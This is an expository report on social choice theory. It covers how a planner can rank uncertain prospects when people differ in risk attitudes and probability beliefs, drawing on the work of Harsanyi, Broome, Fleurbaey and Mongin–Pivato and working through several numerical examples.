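# Aggregating Risk Preferences Ex Post When People Hold Different Beliefs

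## The problem: ranking uncertain options for people who disagree about the odds

Aggregating risk preferences, a problem in welfare economics and ethics, means ranking options with uncertain results on behalf of people who differ in how much risk they accept and in how likely they think each result is. A government choosing where to build flood defences faces this problem, as does a health ministry choosing a vaccination schedule. The literature calls whoever does the ranking the evaluator, the social observer or society; this report uses "planner".

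There are two competing approaches to ranking uncertain options for a group. Under the ex ante approach, the planner works out what an option is worth to each person, given that person's own view of the odds, and then combines these values across people. Under the ex post approach, the planner judges each possible outcome as a whole, based on how everyone would fare in it, and then weighs the outcomes by their probability. The philosopher John Broome and the economist Marc Fleurbaey did the best-known work on the ex post approach, and both used a single probability distribution for the planner and the whole population. But people often disagree about the odds, and it is not obvious how much of the approach still holds when they do.

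### States, prospects and beliefs

A state is one complete way the uncertainty could turn out. A prospect is an option described by the outcome it gives each person in each state. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give the example of someone who leaves for work unsure of the weather. The two states are rain and sunshine. Taking an umbrella is the prospect of staying dry in both states, and leaving it at home is the prospect of getting wet if it rains and staying dry if it's sunny.

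A prospect for several people can be written as a table, with a row for each person and a column for each state. Each cell holds a number, that person's well-being level in that state, on a scale that allows comparison between people. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey 2009) uses this setup and allows the numbers to measure any notion of advantage that the planner thinks relevant.

Economists speak of risk when the probabilities are given, as in roulette, and of uncertainty when they are not, as in a horse race. Everyone uses the same probabilities in roulette, but Mongin and Pivato observe in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that the implicit probabilities in a horse race typically vary from person to person. A person's beliefs are the probabilities they assign to the states.

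In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to recover beliefs from preferences. If a person's preferences over prospects satisfy his seven axioms, then there is exactly one probability distribution over the states, together with a utility function that is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, such that the person always prefers the prospect with the higher value of

Uᵢ(f) = Σₛ pᵢ(s) × uᵢ(wᵢ(s)).

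Here f is the prospect, pᵢ(s) is person i's probability for state s, wᵢ(s) is person i's well-being level in that state under f, and uᵢ turns well-being into utility. The sum is person i's subjective expected utility.

Fleurbaey and Zuber (2016), in *Fair management of social risk*, write utility as an increasing function of well-being and call that function the person's risk attitude. Suppose a gamble leaves someone at a well-being level of 16 or 0 with even odds. A person whose utility equals well-being values the gamble at its average, 8. A person whose utility is the square root of well-being gets a utility of 4 or 0, so their expected utility is 2, the same as from a sure level of 4. That sure level is the gamble's certainty equivalent. If the first person comes to think that the good result has only one chance in four, their certainty equivalent falls from 8 to 4. Caution and pessimism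 can therefore lead to the same valuation, and a planner who wants to treat them differently needs more than that valuation to tell them apart.

### Two orders of aggregation

The ex ante approach goes along the rows of the table first. The planner computes Uᵢ(f) for each person and then applies some rule F to the results:

W(f) = F(U₁(f), …, Uₙ(f)).

The ex post approach goes down the columns first. The planner applies some evaluation V to the well-being levels of everyone in a state, and then takes the average across states with the planner's own probability π:

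W(f) = Σₛ π(s) × V(w₁(s), …, wₙ(s)).

People's beliefs and risk attitudes enter the ex post formula only if the planner builds the beliefs into π and the risk attitudes into V.

Each approach has its own unanimity principle, called a Pareto principle. Under ex ante Pareto, a planner prefers one prospect to another whenever everyone does, each judging by their own beliefs. Under ex post Pareto, a planner ranks one outcome above another whenever everyone is better off in it. Ex post Pareto doesn't depend on beliefs, because an outcome involves no uncertainty.

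An ex post planner also needs a rule for ranking prospects based on how the planner ranks their outcomes. Statewise dominance, a mild rule that decision theorists generally find compelling, requires the planner to prefer one prospect to another if the planner judges the first prospect's outcome better in every state. Fleurbaey defends the rule by imagining an adviser who shares the planner's values and knows the true state. If one prospect has the better outcome in every state, the planner knows the adviser would recommend it, even without knowing the state, and it would be perverse to choose the other prospect.

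He also shows how easily an ex ante planner can do the opposite. Suppose climate change will follow one of two scenarios. In one, the high latitudes gain and the low latitudes suffer; in the other, the reverse happens. Either way, the final distribution of well-being is much worse than without the change. But each person might gain, so everyone's expected utility may be no lower than before. A planner who looks only at expected utilities, even one who cares about equality among them, judges the change harmless while knowing that its result will be bad.

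### Harsanyi's theorem and its common lotteries

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that under certain conditions the two approaches fit together. His theorem concerns lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability attached to each. Suppose that every individual ranks the lotteries over some set of social outcomes by expected utility, that the planner ranks the same lotteries by expected utility, and that the planner obeys the Pareto principle. Then the planner's utility for any lottery L is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant:

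W(L) = a₁U₁(L) + … + aₙUₙ(L) + b.

*Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem* (Pivato) shows that the signs of the weights depend on how closely the planner must follow unanimous preferences. If the planner need only be indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone is, some weights may be negative. If the planner must also find one lottery at least as good as another whenever everyone does, no weight can be negative. If, in addition, the planner must strictly prefer a lottery whenever at least one person does and nobody prefers the other, all the weights are positive.

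Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive the weighted sum with almost no mathematics. Ann likes apples most, Bob likes strawberries most, and both like coconuts least. The derivation sets the planner's utility to 0 when both get coconuts, and compares two lotteries on the toss of a fair coin. In the first, both people get their favourite fruit on heads and coconuts on tails. In the second, Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut on heads, while Ann gets a coconut and Bob a strawberry on tails. Each person has a half chance of a favourite fruit in either lottery, so each is indifferent, and by Pareto the planner must be too. The planner's utility for pleasing both must therefore equal the utility for pleasing Ann alone plus the utility for pleasing Bob alone. If Bob is certain to get a coconut, the planner must rank lotteries over Ann's fruit as Ann does, so the planner's utility for pleasing Ann alone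 is Ann's own utility times a weight. The same goes for Bob, so the planner's utility for pleasing both is a weighted sum of their utilities.

The argument requires everyone to agree on the coin's probabilities. Suppose Ann thinks heads has probability 0.8 and Bob thinks it has probability 0.2. Bob then thinks the first lottery gives him a 0.2 chance of a strawberry and the second a 0.8 chance. He is no longer indifferent between them, so the planner can no longer rank them as equal on the grounds that everyone is indifferent. Harsanyi avoided this problem because his lotteries have fixed probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2019), in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, point out that using a common set of lotteries means assigning the same probabilities to the individuals and society, which is the shared-probability assumption. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism*,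 starts from Savage's framework, where beliefs are personal, and notes that the problem becomes Harsanyi's again if everyone holds the same belief. Mongin proved in 1995 that if people differ in both beliefs and utilities, a planner who maximises subjective expected utility and obeys ex ante Pareto can in general do no better than copy one person's preferences.

Even with shared probabilities, the theorem gives less support than Harsanyi hoped to utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best outcome has the greatest total well-being. It concerns sums of utility, which may be a nonlinear function of well-being. If everyone's utility is the square root of well-being and the weights are equal, the planner prefers two people at level 5 to one at 10 and the other at 0, although total well-being is the same. The planner's dislike of inequality then comes directly from the individuals' dislike of risk.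 Fleurbaey and Zuber find that link unappealing because a society's aversion to inequality and its members' aversion to risk seem to be separate matters.

### A bridge that everyone wants

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) imagined a poor country separated by a river from a fast-growing neighbour. One group expects a bridge to bring in so many goods, people and techniques that the old way of life will disappear, and welcomes the change. The other group treasures the old way of life and thinks it is safe, because they expect only a little extra traffic. They want the bridge for its convenience. Everybody therefore wants the bridge, and an international organisation is ready to build it once the people agree.

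In their 2019 paper, Mongin and Pivato retell the story with an island and a mainland. Nobody knows whether traffic across the bridge will run mostly from the island or mostly towards it. The Islanders prefer traffic from the island and think it more likely, while the Mainlanders prefer traffic towards the island and think that more likely. The original gives no figures, so the ones below are illustrative. The two groups are the same size, having no bridge is worth 0 to everyone, and for now everybody's utility equals their well-being level.

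| | Traffic mostly from the island | Traffic mostly towards the island | Group's probability for traffic mostly from the island | Value the group expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islanders | 6 | −9 | 0.8 | 3 |
| Mainlanders | −9 | 6 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Total | −3 | −3 | | |

The Islanders expect 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 9 = 3, and the Mainlanders, whose odds and payoffs are reversed, also expect 3. Both groups prefer the bridge to nothing, so a planner who accepts ex ante Pareto must build it. A planner who adds up well-being within each state gets −3 whichever way the traffic runs, and so must reject the bridge by statewise dominance. This planner doesn't need probabilities, because the expected total is −3 whatever they are.

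The conflict could not have arisen if the two groups had shared the same probability. Let p be the probability that traffic runs mostly from the island. The Islanders want the bridge only if p is above 0.6, and the Mainlanders only if p is below 0.4, so no single value of p makes both groups want it. With p at 0.5, each group expects −1.5, and the total is −3 in whichever order the planner adds. Mongin used the term "spurious unanimity" for agreement that arises only because differences in belief and in taste cancel out, and he argued that the planner need not respect it.

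Such agreement does not always lead to a loss. Mongin and Pivato's survey uses an example with two people and two states. In each state one person gains 20 and the other loses 10, and the person who gains in one state loses in the other. Each gives probability 0.6 to the state in which they gain, so each expects to gain 8. They agree for conflicting reasons, as in the bridge example, but the total gain is 10 in both states, so a planner who adds up well-being would go ahead.

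### What the planner has to decide

The ex post planner has to decide whose probabilities to use, then whose risk attitude, and then how much weight to give inequality within a state.

In the bridge example, the choice of probability doesn't affect the planner's decision, because the total is the same in both states. It would matter if traffic from the island cost the Mainlanders only 2 instead of 9. Both groups would still want the bridge, but the total would be 4 if traffic runs mostly from the island and −3 if it runs mostly towards it. With the Islanders' probability of 0.8, the planner expects a total of 2.6 and builds. With the Mainlanders' 0.2, the planner expects −1.6 and does not. The expected total is positive only if the probability that traffic runs mostly from the island is above 3/7, and the planner can't tell from the table whether it is.

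People who agree about the odds can still disagree about which risks to take. Suppose everyone accepts that a project has even odds of leaving the whole population at level 16 or at level 0, and that the alternative is level 6 for all. This is an equal-risk prospect: everyone has the same level in each state, so inequality is not an issue. People whose utility equals well-being value the project at 8 and prefer it. People with the square-root curve value it at 4 and prefer the sure 6. The planner has to side with one group or find a way to combine their curves.

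A planner who cares about inequality may have to override people's preferences even when they share both a probability and a risk attitude. Mongin and Pivato compare two prospects that each depend on a fair coin toss. In the first, one person gets 9 and the other gets 81, and the coin decides who gets which. The second works the same way with 25 and 64. Each person expects 45 from the first and 44.5 from the second, so both slightly prefer the first. Suppose the planner judges each state by the sum of the square roots, which gives more weight to gains for the worse off. The first prospect then scores 3 + 9 = 12 in either state and the second scores 5 + 8 = 13, so the planner must choose the second.

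## Where Broome and Fleurbaey use a single probability

Broome and Fleurbaey each use one probability distribution. Broome uses it to assess how good a prospect is for each person, while Fleurbaey gives it to the planner, who uses it to measure everyone's interests. Neither has to assume that people agree about the odds, so each needs another reason to leave people's own beliefs out of the calculation.

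### Broome: from preferences to personal good

Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, started from people's preferences and let their probabilities differ. He used a decision theory that Richard Jeffrey devised and Ethan Bolker put into axioms. In this theory prospects are propositions, such as "I have a refreshing swim with friends". Each proposition has a probability and a utility, and its utility is the average utility of the ways it could come true, weighted by how likely each is. If the swim might bring on cramp, its utility lies between the utilities of a swim with cramp and a swim without.

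Broome assumed that everyone's preferences satisfy the axioms, including the planner's, and that the planner obeys ex ante Pareto. He also assumed that each person cares about something that leaves everyone else indifferent. From this he derived, for every proposition X,

π(X) × W(X) = e₁ × p₁(X) × U₁(X) + … + eₙ × pₙ(X) × Uₙ(X).

Here π and W are the planner's probability and utility, pᵢ and Uᵢ are person i's, and the e's are positive weights. The scales are set so that a proposition certain to be true has utility 0.

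Broome uses the shared probability at the next step, where he has to divide both sides by π(X) to get the planner's utility. If everyone's probability for X equals the planner's, the probabilities cancel, leaving Harsanyi's weighted sum, W(X) = e₁U₁(X) + … + eₙUₙ(X). If the probabilities differ, person i's utility has the weight eᵢ × pᵢ(X) / π(X), which can change from one proposition to the next.

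In one of Broome's counterexamples, exactly one of four propositions, A to D, is true. Two people, here called Ann and Bob, agree on the odds, but the planner disagrees with them.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's utility | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bob's utility | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Ann's and Bob's probability | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Planner's utility | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Planner's probability | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 |

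The proposition that either A or B is true has utility −1 for Ann and 0 for Bob. For the planner, its utility is (1/4 × −1 + 1/8 × 0) / (3/8), or −2/3. The proposition that either C or D is true has utility 1 for Ann, 0 for Bob and 2/5 for the planner. So the planner gives a loss to Ann more weight than an equal gain. The planner satisfies every axiom and obeys ex ante Pareto, yet Broome proves that no permitted rescaling turns the planner's utility into a sum of Ann's and Bob's. If the planner adopted their probabilities and kept the same products of probability and utility, the planner's utilities for the two propositions would be −1/2 and 1/2, and rescaling could turn the planner's utility into that sum.

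Broome considered two ways to secure a shared probability. One is to make assumptions about preferences that are strong enough to imply that everyone has the same probabilities, a result he calls the Probability Agreement Theorem. Because most people put nuclear war near the bottom of their scale, one of these assumptions requires a prospect that is as bad as nuclear war for one person and leaves everyone else indifferent. Broome found it implausible that such a prospect exists.

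The other way is to set preferences aside. In *Utilitarianism and expected utility*, Broome (1987) had already reinterpreted Harsanyi's theorem as a theorem about good, in which a person's utility function represents which prospects are better for that person, whatever they prefer. As Broome argues in *The Coherence of Good* (1991), the relations of being better for a person and being better overall both satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.

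Broome replaces ex ante Pareto with the principle of personal good. Under this principle, two prospects are equally good if they are equally good for each person, and one is better if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. In *Weighing goods*, Broome (1991) calls the usual Pareto principle an "ill-begotten hybrid" because it links people's preferences to the general good. He thinks preferences can bear on what should come about, as they do in a democracy, and each person's good can bear on the general good, but these two links should be kept separate.

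In his 1990 paper, Broome wrote that calling one uncertain prospect better for a person than another presupposes probabilities that are the same for everyone. The probabilities then cancel in the equation above without the implausible assumptions. He therefore had faith in the theorem about good but urged caution about the version concerning preferences.

A medical case that McCarthy's *Probability in Ethics* takes from the philosopher Frank Jackson helps explain why a person's good might not depend on that person's beliefs. A doctor can treat a patient's minor complaint with a mild drug that would partly cure it, or with one of two strong drugs. One strong drug would cure the patient completely and the other would kill him, and the doctor can't tell which is which. The mild drug seems the best prospect for the patient. If the patient is convinced, for no good reason, that a particular strong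 drug is the cure, he may prefer that drug, but his conviction doesn't make it a better prospect for him.

The same move repairs the argument about Ann, Bob and their fruit, which failed when they disagreed about the coin. If the coin is fair, the two lotteries are equally good for each of them whatever they believe, so by the principle of personal good the lotteries are equally good overall. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk follow Broome and state their theorems in terms of value.

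The result for the bridge also differs. If the right probability that traffic will come mostly from the island is 0.5, the bridge is a worse prospect than no bridge for both groups, although both want it, and by the principle of personal good the planner should not build it. If the right probability is 0.8, the bridge is better for the Islanders and worse for the Mainlanders, so the principle doesn't settle whether to build it.

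Mongin similarly distinguishes preference from welfare. A smoker may prefer to go on smoking even though stopping would be better for him, all things considered. Mongin thinks we should take a principle based on everyone's welfare very seriously. Unlike Broome, he still wants a unanimity principle for preferences, provided that the planner also considers people's reasons for those preferences.

Broome expected economists to suspect paternalism. In the preface to *Weighing goods*, he replied that merely speaking of a person's good is not paternalistic, and that his approach allows for cases in which preferences determine what is good for someone. This is a fair defence of the concept, but it is less help to a planner who turns down a bridge that everyone wants, because that planner acts on a judgement about people's good that they reject.

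Broome's use of a single probability does not commit him to any particular attitude to risk. In a chapter of *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* (2008), edited by Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark, he places uncertainty within the theory of good: one should choose the act that leads to the best prospect. He doesn't assume that this is the prospect with the greatest expected good, because that would imply neutrality about risks to good, and a safer prospect with a slightly lower expectation might be better. People can therefore share the probabilities while different curves describe how risk affects their good.

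### Fleurbaey: the planner's best estimate

Fleurbaey starts with the planner, who has a fixed probability for each state. These probabilities are the planner's best estimate of how likely the states are. They also have a second use. For each person i, the planner takes

Eᵢ = Σₛ π(s) × wᵢ(s)

as the correct measure of that person's interests before the uncertainty resolves. This is a plain average of well-being levels, so Fleurbaey assumes a scale on which people's interests call for no further adjustment for risk. Fleurbaey and Zuber later extended the approach to people with different risk attitudes.

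Fleurbaey writes in a footnote that differing beliefs raise no aggregation problem, because the planner uses the planner's own probabilities. Other people's beliefs may have influenced those probabilities, but the analysis begins after the planner has finished updating. So the footnote leaves open how far the planner should have moved towards Ann's opinion or Bob's.

He then imposes three requirements on the planner.

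- **Dominance.** This is statewise dominance, either in its strict form or in a weak form that replaces "better" with "at least as good". Either will do for the theorem.
- **Pareto without risk.** This is ex post Pareto under another name.
- **Pareto for equal risk.** Between two equal-risk prospects, the planner prefers the one that gives everyone a higher expected level, calculated with π.

None of these explicitly requires the planner to maximise an expected value when people end up unequal. Fleurbaey nevertheless proves that the planner must maximise the expected value of the equally distributed equivalent, the level that would be just as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it.

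An example shows how the proof works. Suppose a risky option gives Ann 18 and Bob 6 in state one, and gives both of them 0 in state two. The alternative gives each of them 4 for sure. The planner thinks the two states are equally likely, and in each state gives the worse-off person's level twice the weight of the better-off person's.

1. The planner finds the equally distributed equivalent in each state. For state one it is (2 × 6 + 18) / 3 = 10, and for state two it is 0. Pareto without risk ensures that there is exactly one such level for any outcome. If both people had 5, each would be worse off than with 18 and 6, and if both had 19, each would be better off. The planner's judgement must therefore switch somewhere between these levels. Two different levels can't both be as good as the actual outcome, because the planner would then have to rank them equal although everyone is better off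 at the higher one.

2. The planner replaces each state's outcome by its equivalent. The result is a new prospect in which both people get 10 in state one and 0 in state two. In each state its outcome is exactly as good as the original outcome, so by dominance the two prospects are equally good.

3. The planner compares the new prospect with the sure 4. Both are equal-risk prospects. At probability 0.5, Ann and Bob can each expect 5 from the new prospect, which is more than 4. By Pareto for equal risk, the planner must prefer it.

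4. The original prospect is as good as the new one, and the new one is better than the sure 4. The original prospect is therefore better than the sure 4.

Nothing in the argument depends on these figures. For any prospect f, step 2 produces an equal-risk prospect from which everyone expects the same amount, and the planner ranks prospects by that amount:

W(f) = Σₛ π(s) × e(w₁(s), …, wₙ(s)),

where e is the equally distributed equivalent. Fleurbaey's full proof also covers planners whose rankings jump, for whom no level is exactly as good as the outcome. He moves the equivalents slightly down for one prospect and slightly up for the other, which makes no difference if the margins are small enough.

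The first two steps use no probabilities, but the third needs one that is common to everyone. Ann and Bob face the same 10 or 0, but they expect the same amount only if the same probability applies to both. Suppose the planner used their own beliefs, and Ann's probability for state one is 0.8 while Bob's is 0.2. Ann then expects 8 from the new prospect and Bob expects 2. Anyone whose probability is above 0.4 prefers the gamble to the sure 4, and anyone below it prefers the sure 4, so Ann and Bob disagree. A rule that makes the planner follow unanimous preferences over equal-risk prospects therefore gives no ranking here, and the proof can't continue.

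Fleurbaey avoids this because his third requirement uses π, so the proof holds whatever Ann and Bob believe. But using π makes the requirement harder to describe as respect for their preferences. Suppose both give state one a probability of 0.3. Each expects 3 from the gamble and prefers the sure 4. The planner, who gives state one a probability of 0.5, expects 5 for each and must choose the gamble, which neither wants.

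This result is awkward for Fleurbaey because he criticises other ex post planners for something similar. Take a planner who adds up the square roots of people's levels and maximises the expected total. Even if everyone agrees that the odds are 0.5, this planner rejects the gamble between 10 and 0, because it gives each person an expected square root of about 1.6, against 2 for the sure 4. Yet the gamble is in everyone's interest on Fleurbaey's measure. Aversion to inequality makes the planner more cautious even about a gamble that creates no inequality, and Fleurbaey finds this paternalism hard to justify. His own formula avoids it, because the equivalent of 10 for everyone is 10. But his formula still overrides people's beliefs, which needs a separate defence.

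His remarks on information could supply part of that defence. Suppose a coin decides which of two people gets 4 and which gets 0. The planner doesn't know who will win but knows that the final distribution will be one 4 and one 0. An impartial planner needs no other information, so can judge the outcome directly. When everyone gets 4 on heads and 0 on tails, the planner doesn't know the final distribution, so it makes sense to go by people's expected interests. This reasoning fits best when the planner and the people have the same information. A planner whose odds differ from everyone else's must be relying on information they lack, or on better judgement.

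### Three meanings of a single probability

The same π can stand for three different claims. The table shows what each implies for Ann, who gives state one a probability of 0.8, and Bob, who gives it 0.2.

| What the single probability is | What follows for Ann and Bob | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| The probability that everyone in fact holds | They don't share one, so the theorem doesn't apply | Harsanyi, when his theorem is about preferences |
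| The planner's probability, used in place of theirs | The planner uses it and their disagreement drops out | Fleurbaey |
| The probability that settles how good a prospect is for anyone | At least one of them has it wrong | Broome |

The claim that people actually agree on probabilities is the easiest to test and usually the least plausible. Broome's 2008 chapter, in the volume edited by Fleurbaey and colleagues, calls disagreement about probabilities an empirical fact that Harsanyi ignores. A coin may have an objective probability of landing heads, but in Broome's view there is no objective probability that Scotland will leave the United Kingdom, and rational, well-informed people may give that event different probabilities. He therefore rejects the Pareto principle for prospects but keeps it for complete histories of the world, which contain no uncertainty.

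Fleurbaey's proof requires only a planner who applies one probability distribution to everyone, whether or not they agree with it. It would work equally well if the distribution came from an expert panel or a guess. Agreement does matter for justifying Pareto for equal risk. If people agree with the planner's probabilities, the requirement is a very modest form of respect for their preferences. If they don't, it is a claim about their interests, and its force depends on how good the planner's estimate is.

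Broome makes a claim about what is better for people, so he needs more than a planner who happens to use one probability distribution. In 1990 he specifies only that the probabilities are the same for everyone. Given his remark about Scotland, they can't all be objective probabilities like those of a coin toss. McCarthy describes the difficulties with both objective and subjective probabilities. The philosopher David Lewis's account, the best-known objective one, takes probabilities from the laws in the theory that best combines simplicity, informativeness and fit with the actual world. This makes good sense of coins and radium atoms, but its implications for a run on a particular bank next year are much less clear. Subjective probabilities are available for every event, but the theory behind them allows people to be confident that the world will end today.

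There are at least two ways to fill the gap. Broome's probabilities could be the ones the available evidence supports. Ann and Bob can then be wrong about the odds, as the patient was, and so can the planner. But the evidence may not always support a single number. If it supports anything from 0.3 to 0.6 for state one, an equal-risk gamble that gives 10 in state one and 0 otherwise is worth anything from 3 to 6 to each person, and there may be no fact about whether it is better for them than a sure 4. Alternatively, the probabilities could be those of whoever is making the judgement. A judge applies one set of probabilities to everybody, so Broome's condition holds automatically, and in practice his planner would do what Fleurbaey's does.

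McCarthy treats the choice of probabilities as an ethical one. Someone who thinks ethics is mainly about achieving good outcomes may want only objective probabilities, and accept that many comparisons will have no answer. Someone who sees ethics as a fair compromise among people with different beliefs and goals may want to count everyone's beliefs, even irrational ones. McCarthy assumes a given set of probabilities for most of his chapter, but warns that ethics may have to work with something messier than a single distribution.

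### The conflict that remains

With one probability for everyone, agreement cannot arise from mistaken or conflicting beliefs. Any remaining conflict between the planner and people's expected interests must have another source, and Fleurbaey uses the assumption to show that inequality is one. In another footnote he accepts that unanimity may be spurious when beliefs differ. But he argues that even when beliefs are the same, preferences formed before the uncertainty resolves deserve less respect than preferences about the final outcomes, because they are formed in ignorance.

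He tests the limits of ex ante Pareto by slightly strengthening the equal-risk requirement. Suppose that a group faces an equal risk while everybody else faces none. Under the stronger requirement, the planner must prefer whatever gives each member of that group a higher expected level. This seems modest, since nobody outside the group gains or loses. The three prospects below follow Fleurbaey's example and depend on a fair coin toss.

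| | Ann, heads | Ann, tails | Bob, heads | Bob, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ann gambles | 4.01 | 0.01 | 2 | 2 |
| Both gamble | 2.99 | 0.99 | 2.99 | 0.99 |

Ann can expect 2.01 if she gambles alone and 2 if she plays safe. Bob's level is 2 either way, so the planner must prefer "Ann gambles" to "Safe". When both gamble, each can expect 1.99, so the planner must prefer "Safe" to "Both gamble". The planner must therefore prefer "Ann gambles" to "Both gamble".

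On heads, "Both gamble" gives both people a level of 2.99, while the alternative gives them 4.01 and 2. On tails, "Both gamble" gives both people 0.99, while the alternative gives them 0.01 and 2. The planner who gives the worse-off person double weight values the alternative at 2.67 on heads and 0.67 on tails, and so finds "Both gamble" better in both cases. Dominance therefore rules out ranking "Both gamble" lower. Any planner who prefers equality among sure outcomes runs into the same contradiction if the extra amount Ann gets from gambling is small enough.

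Fleurbaey proves that a planner who accepts both dominance and the stronger requirement must give up the preference for equality and rank prospects by a weighted sum of people's expected levels. This is close to Harsanyi's conclusion, but Fleurbaey doesn't assume that the planner maximises expected utility.

If the planner keeps the preference for equality instead, the value of Ann's gamble depends on how well off Bob is. Suppose Ann can have either a gamble that gives her 4 on heads and 0 on tails or a sure 2, and whoever is worse off still gets double weight. If Bob is at 2, the gamble is worth 1.67 on average and the sure option is worth 2, so the planner rejects the gamble. If Bob is at 5, both are worth 3 and the planner is indifferent. The planner's judgment changes even though Bob faces no risk in either case and Ann's prospects are the same. Fleurbaey regards this as a real drawback.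 Only the dead face no risk at all, so how well off past generations were could affect how a planner judges risks to people now living.

Broome's theorem leads to a similar choice. When everyone shares the same probabilities, the principle of personal good makes the value of a prospect a sum of individual utilities. If utility is the same as well-being, an equal gain in well-being counts the same whoever receives it. This conflicts with the priority view, which holds that benefits to the worse off matter more. One response is to deny that utility and well-being are the same. Rabinowicz argues in *Prioritarianism for prospects* (2002) that defenders of priority should instead reject the principle of personal good for uncertain prospects. They can then accept that a prospect is better for each person, by shared probabilities, and still deny that it is better overall. Fleurbaey also rejects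 the principle when a prospect would leave people unequal, but he keeps it when everyone faces the same risk together.

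## What fails when beliefs differ

When one probability serves for everyone, Fleurbaey's planner departs from people's expected interests only because of inequality. When beliefs differ, even a planner who cares nothing for equality runs into trouble. Suppose the planner takes the ex ante approach in its simplest form and adds up everyone's subjective expected utility:

W(f) = Σᵢ Uᵢ(f) = Σᵢ Σₛ pᵢ(s) × uᵢ(wᵢ(s)).

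The order of the two sums doesn't affect the result, so the planner can also go down the columns first:

W(f) = Σₛ [p₁(s) × u₁(w₁(s)) + … + pₙ(s) × uₙ(wₙ(s))].

The bracket is the planner's valuation of the outcome in state s. It weights person i's utility by pᵢ(s), so people who think a state likely count for more in that state than people who think it unlikely. If everyone has the same belief, the common probability factors out of the bracket and leaves the plain sum of utilities in every state, but if beliefs differ, the weights stay inside.

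In the bridge example, the Islanders count four times as much as the Mainlanders in one state and a quarter as much in the other.

| | Traffic mostly from the island | Traffic mostly towards the island |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the Islanders | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Weight on the Mainlanders | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Weighted sum for the bridge | 3 | 3 |
| Unweighted sum for the bridge | −3 | −3 |

The weighted sums come to +6 over the two states, so this planner builds the bridge. In each state, the group that gains has the larger weight.

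The planner's ranking of outcomes also changes with the state. Suppose an outcome gives the Islanders 6 and the Mainlanders −9. If traffic runs mostly from the island, the planner values this outcome at 3 and prefers it to having no bridge. In the other state, the planner would value the same levels at 0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 9 = −6 and prefer having no bridge. An ex post planner can't do this, because the ex post formula applies one evaluation V to every state.

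Fixed weights don't solve the problem. If the planner multiplies the Islanders' utility by the same number a in both states, the Islanders count 4a times as much as the Mainlanders in one state and a/4 times as much in the other. The two ratios differ whatever a is.

### Why the beliefs have to match

The same argument works for any number of people. Suppose a planner ranks prospects by a weighted sum of expected utilities, with weight aᵢ on person i, and that this ranking also fits the ex post formula with probability π and a single evaluation V. Then, leaving constants aside, in every state

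π(s) × V = a₁ × p₁(s) × u₁ + … + aₙ × pₙ(s) × uₙ.

V is the same in every state only if, for each person i, aᵢ × pᵢ(s) / π(s) is the same in every state. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so that constant must equal aᵢ. Each person therefore either has aᵢ = 0, and so doesn't count, or has the same probabilities as the planner.

This derivation assumes that the planner adds up expected utilities. Mongin and Pivato reach the same conclusion without assuming that anyone maximises expected utility. They require only that

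- the planner obeys ex ante Pareto, and sides with a person who prefers one prospect when nobody else prefers the other;
- the planner has a ranking of outcomes that is the same in every state and doesn't depend on what would have happened in other states.

They also assume that everyone prefers a higher level to a lower one in each state, that small changes never make a ranking jump, and that any combination of levels is possible. The proof again uses the table with a row for each person and a column for each state.

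1. If two prospects differ only in Ann's row, ex ante Pareto makes the planner rank them as Ann does, whatever the other rows contain. If they differ only in one column, the second requirement makes the planner's ranking independent of the other columns.

2. A ranking that treats both rows and columns separately in this way must be a sum over the cells. Each cell has its own function of the level in it, and the planner adds up the results.

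3. Because the planner ranks outcomes in the same way in every column, the planner must trade Ann's level against Bob's on the same terms in every state. The function for each cell must therefore be a number for the column times a function for the row, π(s) × uᵢ.

4. Ann's own preferences are the planner's ranking of changes in her row. She must therefore be maximising expected utility with probabilities π, and so must everyone else.

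A numerical example illustrates Step 3. Suppose Ann counts four times as much as Bob in both states, with weights of 0.8 for Ann and 0.2 for Bob in state one, and 0.2 and 0.05 in state two. Each person's weight is then four times as large in state one as in state two, so both must think state one is four times as likely. More generally, if the ratio of Ann's weight to Bob's is the same in both states, the ratio of the state-one weight to the state-two weight is the same for both people.

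The conclusion is odd because the requirements mostly concern the planner, yet they restrict what everyone else may believe. Mongin and Pivato call it undesirable. Since people do disagree about the odds, the result implies that no planner can meet both requirements.

### Dictators, shared tastes and other exceptions

In 1979 the economists Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser examined groups that combine their members' probabilities and utilities separately. A committee might average its members' probabilities, add up their utilities, and choose whatever has the highest expected total. Hylland and Zeckhauser reached another impossibility result. If members disagree about the odds, such a group can respect unanimous preferences in general only by letting one member dictate. This committee, for instance, would turn down the bridge that both groups want.

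Mongin's *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995) obtained similar results from Savage's axioms. In the 1993 version, Mongin explains that the planner faces too many conditions at once. The planner's probability must be a weighted combination of individual probabilities, the planner's utility must be a weighted combination of individual utilities, and the product of the two must match the weighted sum of individual expected utilities. Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* repeated the analysis for a framework in which each state yields a lottery with known odds. The results depend on how people differ and on how strictly the planner must follow their preferences.

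| How people differ | The planner follows preferences that everyone shares | The planner also sides with anyone whose preference nobody opposes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's probabilities are a combination of other people's | The planner takes over one person's utility | Possible only if all have the same utility, up to rescaling |
| Nobody's utility is a combination of other people's | The planner takes over one person's probabilities | Possible only if all have the same probabilities |
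| Both | The planner copies one person entirely | Impossible |

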